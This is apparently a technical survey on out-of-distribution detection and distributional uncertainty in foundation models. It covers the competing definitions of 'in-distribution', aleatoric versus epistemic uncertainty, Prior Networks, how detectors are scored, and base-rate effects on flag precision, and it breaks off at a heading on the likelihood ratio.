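# Distributional Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Foundation Models

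## Distribution shift, uncertainty and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain. A common example is an image classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given a photograph of an airplane. The network turns the photograph into an internal representation (its *features*), turns the features into one raw score per class (the *logits*), and rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Because cat and dog are the only classes, the network has to divide the probability between them. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats, the network can confidently classify it as a dog rather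 than give the even split one might hope for, though it looks like neither animal. *Distributional uncertainty* is the uncertainty in a prediction that comes from such a mismatch between training and use.

### What shifts, and how far

In this setting, a distribution assigns a probability to every pair of input and correct label. The *training distribution* is the source of the examples a model learned from, and the *test distribution* is the source of the inputs it receives after training. Researchers call an input *in-distribution* (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as a stated reference set, usually the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution.

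"Different" can be interpreted in more than one way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference if some region contains nearly all of the new distribution and essentially none of the reference. By this definition, images of airplanes are OOD relative to images of cats and dogs, but scans from a hospital that sees the same diseases as the training hospital in different proportions are not, because any single scan could have come from either hospital. A looser usage, in which any change of distribution counts as OOD, is also common.

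Two kinds of shift matter most here. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but their correct labels are still among the known ones, as with a cartoon or a badly blurred photograph of a dog. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes missing from the reference set, as the airplane does, so the classifier has no correct answer available. Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift should trigger a detector. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as ID because a classifier ought to recognise it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. Whether flagging an unfamiliar breed is a false alarm or a correct detection therefore depends on which standard is used.

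OOD inputs also differ in difficulty. *Near* OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, while *far* OOD inputs plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. They could not sort by meaning for ImageNet-1k, the field's standard reference set, because it has 1,000 classes of photographs and nearly any image resembles one of them. Instead, they sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. On that benchmark "far" roughly means "easy", and detectors score higher on the far group partly because its test sets were chosen that way.

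An unusual input is not necessarily OOD. If one in ten thousand cat photographs in the training distribution shows a hairless cat, such a photograph is rare but still in-distribution. Li and colleagues distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection because an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, without any distribution shift.

### Three meanings of "in-distribution" for a foundation model

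The cat-and-dog classifier has one training set, so the reference is obvious. A *foundation model*, which is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks, has no single training set in that sense. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which a language model, for example, learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. *Post-training* covers the smaller stages that follow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a chat model as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then optimisation against judgments of which of two answers is better. Image models often go through a simpler sequence of pretraining on a huge image collection and then fine-tuning on the labelled pictures of one task.

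"In-distribution" can refer to the pretraining data. This is the natural reading if the question is whether the model was trained on anything similar to the input. It is also the hardest reading to apply because, as Zhao notes, the pretraining mixture is usually opaque, and outsiders cannot say exactly what it covers.

Many papers instead use "in-distribution" (ID) to refer to the fine-tuning data. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) defines ID as the distribution the fine-tuning examples are drawn from, and OOD as any departure from it, whether in input appearance, class balance or the relation between inputs and labels.

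The remaining definition of OOD depends only on the classes the user names. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, can classify images if the user provides a list of class names and takes the best match. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that researchers now define an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of those classes. They stress that the pretraining data has no bearing on this definition. An airplane is OOD if the list is "cat, dog", even if CLIP saw a million airplanes in pretraining.

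The three references can easily differ. For example, a developer might take a model pretrained broadly on web images, fine-tune it on ordinary pet photographs, and declare the classes "cat" and "dog".

| Input | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Declared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of a tabby cat | in | in | in |
| Photograph of an airplane | in | out | out |
| Cartoon of a dog | in | out | in |
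| Cat seen through a new type of sensor | out | out | in |

Published benchmarks have the same problem. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested several image networks that were pretrained with the labels of ImageNet-21k, a much larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-OOD, a well-known test set, takes its supposedly unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k, so such networks may have learned those classes by name during pretraining. A good score could reflect either an ability to detect novelty or knowledge of the "novel" class, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Language models raise a similar question. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of the same detectors on pretrained models before and after fine-tuning on the ID data, which changes what the model has seen but not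 the declared task.

### Uncertainty in its ordinary senses

The most common measure of how undecided a prediction is comes from information theory. The *entropy* of a set of class probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in bits. A cat-and-dog classifier that outputs fifty-fifty has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two classes allow. At 99% dog and 1% cat the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Entropy measures the spread of the output and nothing else, so an airplane that comes out as 99% dog also has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

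Researchers usually classify uncertainty by whether it can be reduced. More data or modelling effort cannot reduce *aleatoric* uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings vary slightly and repeating the measurement does not make any single reading less noisy. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. His example is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats and gives the class "cat" low probabilities, but both problems shrink once the developer adds cat photographs and retrains it.

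Entropy alone cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One way to try is to train several networks on the same data and compare their outputs. Suppose the average prediction of ten networks for a picture is 50% "cat" and 50% "dog". If each network predicts fifty-fifty, they agree that the picture is ambiguous, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. If five put all their probability on "cat" and five on "dog", the picture may be clear but the networks may not have learned to classify it, which is epistemic uncertainty. *Mutual information* measures this difference as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second. A high value means that plausible models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low, since networks that learned to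 tell dogs from cats by the same features may all classify an airplane as a dog.

Researchers disagree about where distributional uncertainty belongs in this scheme. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as uncertainty due to inputs from a region the training data does not cover, and notes that some methods model it separately from the other two.

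### From a score to a flag

Nearly every detector has an *OOD score* and a threshold. The score is a number that the detector computes for each input from the model's features, logits or output probabilities, or from the input itself. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector flags the input as OOD, and the system may abstain or pass the case to a person. Otherwise, the system uses the model's prediction. For the pet classifier, the score might be one minus the larger of the two probabilities, so that less confident predictions score higher. Some papers reverse the scale and flag low scores instead, which is equivalent.

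Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. For example, if three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

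A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad errors on some inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, used the entropy of its predictions as the OOD score, and tested it on pictures of clothing. This task is among the easiest in the field, and the AUROC was 0.97, but the predictions had very low entropy for some of the clothes and high entropy for some malformed digits.

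A system in use runs at one threshold, so papers also report an error rate at a fixed operating point, *FPR@95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Papers differ on which group they count as positive. *In or Out?* (2023) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found both versions in papers that cite one another, with no mention of the switch. The first release of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted ID inputs as positive, the reverse of version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD inputs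 positive but describes FPR@95 as the error rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified.

The two versions can give very different figures for the same detector. Suppose the scores of ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and those of OOD inputs follow one centred on 2 with standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.81 whichever group is treated as positive. With 95% of ID inputs accepted, the detector misses about 43% of the OOD inputs. With 95% of OOD inputs caught, it wrongly flags about 90% of the ID inputs. A useless detector scores about 95% on both, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes for its own comparison, so 90% is close to worthless, while 43% indicates some ability to detect OOD inputs. A developer can set the first threshold with ID data alone, but the second requires a sample of the OOD inputs the detector will face, which developers usually lack.

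### What the flags are worth in use

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. Becktor and colleagues count this as a merit of AUROC, and it is one for comparing scores. But someone who has to act on the flags most needs to know what fraction of flagged inputs are actually OOD. That fraction depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither metric can provide it.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD. A detector whose threshold keeps 95% of the ID inputs misses 60% of the OOD ones. That miss rate is realistic for hard cases. The best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on ordinary supervised classifiers missed 64.4% of the 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, all of which the original annotators had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes.

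| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 535 flags, of which 40 (about 7.5%) are correct and 495 are false alarms. Of the 9,465 unflagged inputs, 60 (0.6%) are OOD, which is not much lower than the 1% in the original stream. Even if the detector caught every OOD input at the same threshold, only 100 of 595 flags (17%) would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain.

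The same arithmetic applies to a medical test for a rare disease. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, one person in a thousand has an infection and the test is right 80% of the time, so somebody who tests positive has a 0.4% chance of being infected. Benchmarks tend to hide this effect because their makers can include as many OOD inputs as they like. On 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD inputs, the detector in the table would raise 2,250 flags, of which 2,000 (89%) would be correct.

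A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images whose tasks include almonds and wheat, proposes reporting the error rate with 99% of ID inputs accepted, because rejecting 5% of good data is typically unacceptable in real use. In the example, this would cut false alarms from 495 to 99. The detector could also catch fewer than 40 of the OOD inputs, and how many fewer depends on the score. Measuring the effect takes a lot of data, because with 1,000 ID images, only the ten highest scores determine where a 99% threshold falls.

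### Detecting a shift and coping with one

A detector can work well on a model that performs poorly on new data, and vice versa. Zhao imagines a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It is highly accurate on the images it accepts, but the hospital with the new scanner gets no predictions for that scanner's images. Performing well under a shift, called *OOD generalization*, means classifying those images correctly. The short essay *Distributional Shift and Distributional Uncertainty* describes a choice between reducing distributional uncertainty, by training on a much broader range of data, and detecting the inputs affected by it.

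No method guarantees good performance under every shift, as Zhao shows with a short proof. Suppose some region of possible inputs never occurs in training but does occur in use. Two worlds could agree on all the training data but assign opposite labels inside that region. A learner that sees only the training data produces the same model in both worlds, so the model is wrong in that region in at least one of them. Generalization therefore always depends on an assumption about what stays constant, for instance that a tumour looks much the same on different scanners.

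The two goals can also conflict. The better a model copes with covariate shift, the less reason there is to flag anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore include *full-spectrum* detection, in which blurred or stylised pictures of known classes join the ID side of the test and flagging them lowers a detector's score. They report that every current method does much worse on this than on the standard test. Under semantic shift with a fixed set of answers, every answer is wrong, so a flag is the only useful output. With a model like CLIP, the user can also add "airplane" to the list, which makes the photograph in-distribution by the declared-classes standard.

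## Whether distributional uncertainty is aleatoric, epistemic or a third kind

The right response to an uncertain prediction depends on the source of the uncertainty. A system should pass a badly blurred photograph to a person, while a developer whose classifier was trained on too few cat photographs should collect more of them. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, argued that an input unlike the training data calls for a different response, collecting data from the source of that input. They therefore treated distributional uncertainty as a third kind, alongside data uncertainty (their term for aleatoric) and model uncertainty (their term for epistemic). In their view, earlier methods either confused it with data uncertainty or included it in model uncertainty without separating it out.

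### An extra layer between the model and the label

Training sets a network's parameters, written θ below, but the training data D never settles them completely. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over all the settings that remain plausible and averages their predictions for an input x:

P(c | x, D) = ∫ P(c | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where c is a class. Malinin and Gales inserted one more unknown, the set of class probabilities μ that is right for this input:

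P(c | x, D) = ∫∫ p(c | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ.

The factor p(θ | D) expresses model uncertainty, since it spreads over many parameter settings when data is scarce. The middle factor, p(μ | x, θ), expresses distributional uncertainty. It can concentrate on one set of class probabilities or spread across almost all possible sets. The factor p(c | μ) expresses data uncertainty, which remains even when the class probabilities are known. For a blurred pet, p(μ | x, θ) should concentrate near μ = (0.5, 0.5), while for the airplane it should spread over (0.5, 0.5), (0.99, 0.01) and all other values.

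Averaging over μ gives back the ordinary formula, so the extra layer does not change the prediction. It only shows how widely μ may vary around that prediction. A *Prior Network* outputs this middle layer directly, but the networks that Malinin and Gales built contain only two of the three layers. Averaging over θ is intractable for a large network, so they used a single trained setting of the parameters, and their experiments do not separate distributional uncertainty from model uncertainty within one system.

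### Three Dirichlet distributions compared

They chose the *Dirichlet distribution* for the middle layer, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add to one. With three classes it has three positive parameters, α₁, α₂ and α₃, and its density at the probabilities μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ is proportional to μ₁^(α₁−1) μ₂^(α₂−1) μ₃^(α₃−1). The average probability of class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the three parameters. A large α₀ concentrates the distribution around that average, and α = (1, 1, 1) makes every set of probabilities equally likely.

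An ordinary classifier in effect outputs only the distribution's average, and standard training depends only on that average. Multiplying all three parameters by the same number changes the distribution's width but not its average, so a network cannot learn the right width from standard training.

The table shows what an ideal Prior Network might output for a clear picture, an ambiguous one and an OOD one. The entropies use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

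| | Clear picture | Ambiguous picture | OOD picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | (100, 1, 1) | (100, 100, 100) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Predicted probabilities | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Total entropy | 0.110 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Expected entropy | 0.102 | 1.095 | 0.833 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.265 |
| Differential entropy | −7.25 | −4.52 | −0.69 |

Total entropy is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and expected entropy is the average entropy of the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet generates. Mutual information is again the difference between them. The expected entropy equals ψ(α₀+1) − Σ (α_c/α₀) ψ(α_c+1), where ψ is the digamma function. When the α_c are whole numbers, this reduces to sums of fractions. For (1, 1, 1), the expected entropy is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 5/6, or 0.833. The total entropy is ln 3, or 1.099, so the mutual information is 0.265.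 *Differential entropy* is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, −∫ p(μ) ln p(μ) dμ. It can be negative, and it is highest when the Dirichlet is flat.

An ordinary classifier cannot distinguish the ambiguous picture from the OOD one, since it outputs one third for each class in both cases. Mutual information does distinguish them, because it is about 80 times higher for the OOD picture. But expected entropy still makes up 0.833 of the flat Dirichlet's 1.099 nats. By this measure, three quarters of the uncertainty about an input the network has learned nothing about counts as data uncertainty, because a flat distribution includes many nearly even class probabilities, such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

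### Training and the first tests

Malinin and Gales trained a network to produce these outputs by giving it two kinds of target. The target for an ID image is a sharp Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class, with α₀ set by hand (100 for CIFAR-10), and the target for an OOD image is the flat Dirichlet. The training loss adds up the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between output and target for both groups. This divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical.

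Training with this loss requires OOD images, and Malinin and Gales used substitutes for them. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they generated artificial images near the edge of the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs in 100 other classes.

The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that nearly all the Prior Network's improvement came with its new training, which included OOD photographs, and almost none from the measure that the extra layer makes possible. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, as the OOD set, an ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.875 using its largest class probability as the score. The Prior Network reached 0.943 with the same score and 0.946 with differential entropy. Malinin and Gales attributed the small difference between scores to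 the data, because the classes in these sets are distinct and a detector has few ambiguous ID images to confuse with OOD ones. The largest probability worked slightly better than differential entropy on a different task, detecting the classifier's own mistakes on ID images.

They then made the digits ambiguous by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to pixel values that run from −1 to 1, in both training and testing. The OOD set was handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. One of the methods they compared was *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a single network many times with random units switched off and compares the predictions as if they came from an ensemble of separate models.

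| Network and score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Entropy fails here because it is high for both noisy digits and unfamiliar characters, as the three Dirichlets suggest. Differential entropy's performance hardly drops, which is the best evidence in the paper that a network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. But the mutual information of the same Prior Network does worse than chance, although Malinin and Gales had also introduced it as a measure of distributional uncertainty.

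A year later, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) described a flaw in the original loss that would produce such a reversal. If annotators label one sort of blurred pet "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the target distribution under the original loss has one sharp peak at "cat" and another at "dog". A single Dirichlet can cover both peaks only if its parameters are small, but the network should produce a small α₀ only for OOD inputs. The revised loss swaps the order of the two distributions inside the KL divergence, which averages the target parameters. Targets of (101, 1) for "cat" and (1, 101) for "dog" average to (51, 51), which gives a sharp peak at fifty-fifty.

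Small parameters could also explain why differential entropy kept working despite the noise. A Dirichlet with α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) puts most of its weight on near-certain predictions that contradict one another. Its mutual information is 0.84 nats, compared with 0.27 for the flat distribution, but its differential entropy is −13.0, compared with −0.7 for the flat distribution. If the noisy digits received Dirichlets like this, mutual information would rank them as further out of distribution than the Omniglot characters, but differential entropy would not.

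In a test on three overlapping artificial classes, the original loss did give higher mutual information where the classes met than outside the training data, and the revised loss corrected this. On CIFAR-10, the revised loss also cut the Prior Network's classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%. The network still depended on OOD training images. When trained on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as its OOD examples, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 against photographs of scenes but only 0.578 against CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ensemble of five networks reached 0.765. Malinin and Gales attributed the low score to the choice of OOD images and the classifier's weak grasp of CIFAR-100. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) reported in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* that even Dirichlet-based Prior Networks often cannot distinguish ID inputs that are ambiguous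 among several classes from OOD inputs, and they proposed another loss.

By 2019, Malinin and Gales no longer treated distributional uncertainty as a third kind. They divided total uncertainty into data uncertainty and "knowledge uncertainty", and gave "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for the latter.

### Whether the designer could reduce it

In the essay *Distributional Uncertainty*, David Williams counts as aleatoric only the uncertainty that would remain if the model's designer had all the data anyone could collect and a perfect network architecture.

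Distributional uncertainty about unfamiliar views of known classes counts as epistemic by this test, because a model makes fewer errors on them after training on more varied data. If a pet classifier fails on cartoons of dogs, the designer can add cartoons of dogs to the training set. More data doesn't fix errors on classes that are missing from the label list. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about every airplane, no matter how large the network is or how many pet photographs it learns from. Williams concludes that uncertainty from unknown classes is aleatoric for a model with a fixed list of labels.

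The designer can also change the list of classes, either by letting the model choose among all the classes anyone might name, as CLIP does in principle, or by adding an "undefined" or "void" class and training the model on examples of it. In both cases an ideal model could avoid all errors, so the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. For Williams, the kind of uncertainty therefore depends on how the designer sets up the model and is not a fixed property of the input.

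One objection is that Williams explains aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity inherent in the test examples, but a clear photograph of an airplane is not ambiguous. The model's uncertainty about it still meets his condition of being irreducible, because the obstacle to reducing it is the set of answers the model may give.

The disagreement is about what counts as fixed, and it also arises outside OOD detection. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, give the example of a linear model fitted to a curved relationship. Some error would remain even with infinite data. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model within a chosen class call this error aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because a designer could choose a more flexible class. A missing label is an extreme version of the same problem, because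 the label list is part of the chosen class. Williams's point about reducibility therefore stands, but the name "aleatoric" is misleading because it suggests that a measure of ambiguity would detect airplanes, when a classifier that outputs 99% "dog" for an airplane shows almost no ambiguity.

The "void" class is also limited in practice because its designer can include only the kinds of input that come to mind. A Prior Network's flat target works much like a "void" label, and the AUROC of 0.578 on CIFAR-10 shows how poorly such training can transfer from the OOD images used in training to those met later.

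### Distributional uncertainty as part of epistemic uncertainty

The Bayesian framework treats distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty. The training data leaves many parameter settings plausible. Ideally, these settings agree on inputs like the training data and disagree increasingly on inputs far from it, so model uncertainty rises on OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales accepted this as a goal but doubted that anyone could guarantee it for a network with tens of millions of parameters. In their 2018 tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as the OOD set, the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout gave an AUROC of 0.837, below the 0.901 from an ordinary network's largest class probability. This result is evidence against Monte Carlo dropout, a rough approximation to the Bayesian ideal, but doesn't show whether a better approximation would work.

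Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, also classify distributional uncertainty as epistemic, as one of five sources. The other four are limits on what the model class can express, systematic errors from finite data and training constraints, the random draw of training examples, and randomness in the training procedure. They object that existing estimates cover only some of these sources. On artificial data, for instance, an ensemble made a systematic error in a region with almost no noise. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and the error appeared as aleatoric uncertainty.

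Researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but they usually measure it by mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. The proof uses coin flips, but a similar example can be drawn from medical imaging. Suppose a network has to report whether a tumour is on the left or the right, and all its training images come from an old scanner. A new scanner mirrors either all of its images or none, with equal probability. Anyone who knew which was true could read every new image correctly, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the mutual information is one bit. Collecting more images from the old scanner would not reduce this uncertainty, because they reveal nothing about the new one, but a single labelled image from the new scanner would remove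 it.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty by which data would reduce it. The "sample-reducible" part shrinks with more data from the same source, while the "mechanism-reducible" part shrinks only with data from another source. Uncertainty about unfamiliar views of known classes closely fits the mechanism-reducible part. In effect, this brings back a third category, and the recommended action is the one Malinin and Gales originally wanted that category to trigger. Young defines the category by what would reduce the uncertainty, whereas Malinin and Gales defined it by a layer in a formula.

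The boundary is less clear when the other source contributes a small share of the training data. Young shows that if the share is η, the number of samples needed to remove the uncertainty grows in proportion to 1/η. If one image in 10,000 came from the new scanner, a training set of 300 images would most likely contain none, and almost all the uncertainty would remain. With so little data, mutual information is nearly the same for a rare kind of input as for an entirely new one.

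Young's results also cast doubt on the usual way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to measure how much the members of an ensemble disagree. In a simulated problem where the true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout, the estimate from ensembles of eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network had learned the same hedged prediction. For linear models that fit one dataset exactly, Young finds that disagreement depends on the size of the random starting parameters, which the developer chooses. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, so the results give reason to doubt their estimates but don't show that they must fail.

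### Domain uncertainty

All the measures so far take the input as given and ask which label it should have. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that the input needs a measure of its own. They call it *domain uncertainty* and write it as p(x | D), the probability density of the input given the training data. A low density means that the input is implausible as a member of the training domain. They combine it with the usual prediction in a joint distribution:

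p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D),

where y is the label. If a pet classifier outputs 99% "dog" for an airplane, the second factor is close to one, but a good model of pet photographs would make the first factor very small. For a blurred cat, the first factor could be ordinary while the second is split between the labels.

One reason they give is that disagreement among an ensemble of M networks can add at most log M to the uncertainty, however strange the input. Another is that all the networks can be confidently wrong together. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. For each of several uncertainty scores, they removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was lowest when they used epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty and the largest class probability did better, and multiplying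 the class probability by the true input density did better still. No deployed system has the true density, so the experiment shows how valuable a perfect domain score would be, but not how close a real one could come.

Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Accurate models of high-dimensional inputs such as images are hard to learn, and earlier researchers found that generative models sometimes assign higher density to OOD data than to ID data. A low value of the joint distribution could come from either a strange input or an uncertain label, so a developer who wants to know which has to keep the two factors separate. Rare ID inputs, such as the hairless cat, also have low density. A warning about the hairless cat is a false alarm if the goal is to decide whether an input is OOD, but it may be useful to Aldomà and colleagues, who treat p(x | D) as a graded signal of how far a model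 can be trusted.

### Doubts about the split itself

Asking whether distributional uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic assumes that the two categories are sound. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that they are not, because researchers use each word for several different quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty" may refer to how much a model's predictive entropy would fall given infinitely more data, to the entropy of its parameters, or to mutual information. These quantities can differ. For example, two networks with different parameters may make identical predictions, so uncertainty about parameters need not mean uncertainty about labels. Mutual information only estimates the eventual fall in entropy, and it did so poorly in their tests with little data, even though the models were simple enough for exact calculation. They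 also consider it misleading to say, as is common, that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not.

Their replacement starts from a decision and a *loss function*, which scores how bad each action is in each possible situation. A model's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss of any action, calculated under the model's own beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, the uncertainty is the variance. If the model has to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the uncertainty is the entropy. For a classifier with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, it is one minus the largest class probability. The reducible part is the amount by which further data is expected to lower the uncertainty, and it has a definite value only after someone specifies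 the loss, the learning method and how the new data will be collected. This agrees with Williams's finding about the label list and Young's about the source of the data, that uncertainty can be called reducible only relative to a stated means of reducing it.

The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so it does not solve the airplane problem. Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 10 and asking a person carries a loss of 1. The system should then ask whenever the predicted chance of error exceeds 10%. If the classifier labels an airplane "dog" with 99% confidence, the expected loss from answering is only 0.1, so the system answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model deserves trust, and that developers have to check predictions against outside evidence.

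Kirchhof and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing definitions. Suppose training has left two plausible models for a yes-or-no question, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible. A definition based on how much training data lies near the input gives no fixed answer. Mutual information and differential entropy conflict in the same way for the Dirichlet distribution with α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

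Interactive systems make the boundary even harder to draw. When a chatbot cannot answer from the conversation so far, its uncertainty is irreducible until it asks a follow-up question and learns more. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. They still consider the two terms useful as rough descriptions, but advise saying exactly what an estimate is for and judging it on that task.

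### How the choice affects a detector

Each view of distributional uncertainty suggests a different OOD score, and different data to build it with.

| View | Natural OOD score | OOD examples needed in training | Action after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, given a fixed label list | Output of one network trained to recognise OOD examples | Yes | Extend the label list |
| Part of model uncertainty | Disagreement within an ensemble | No | Collect data from the new source |
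| A separate layer (Prior Networks) | Differential entropy of the output Dirichlet | Yes | Collect data from the new source, and send ambiguous ID inputs to a person |
| Domain uncertainty | Density of the input | No | Withhold the prediction |

The classification matters partly because it can affect how much computation detection takes. Williams notes that methods for epistemic uncertainty often run many versions of a model on each input, which takes time and memory. If a developer can treat distributional uncertainty as a property of the data, they can train a single network on OOD examples to recognise it in one pass. A Prior Network saves time and memory in the same way. Both detectors, however, depend on which OOD examples the developer chose. An ensemble doesn't require that choice, but it relies on its members disagreeing about inputs that none of them has seen.

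Of the four, only a density score does not depend on the labels. It can run before the classifier and reject an image of an airplane even when every network in an ensemble would label it a dog. For the same reason, it may reject a cartoon of a dog that the classifier would have labelled correctly. That rejection is an error if the detector is meant to find wrong answers, but not if it is meant to find inputs from a new distribution. Classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric, epistemic or a third kind does not determine which of these a developer needs.

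Developers can also use several scores without deciding what kind of uncertainty each one measures. Kirchhof and colleagues describe recent methods that first check whether an input is too far from the training data, then check how uncertain the classifier is between classes. Either check can block the prediction. In the pet example, the first check could catch the airplane and the second could catch the blurred cat. The first check might also reject the hairless cat, and the system would then withhold a prediction that could have been right.

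## What an ideal detector would compute

A developer who knew the exact densities of ID inputs, p_id(x), and of the OOD inputs the system would meet, p_ood(x), could build the best possible detector. It would flag an input when the *likelihood ratio* p_ood(x)/p_id(x) exceeded a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the underlying result in 1933. The ratio is a useful standard of comparison because measures such as entropy and mutual information estimate something else.

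### Why the likelihood ratio is optimal

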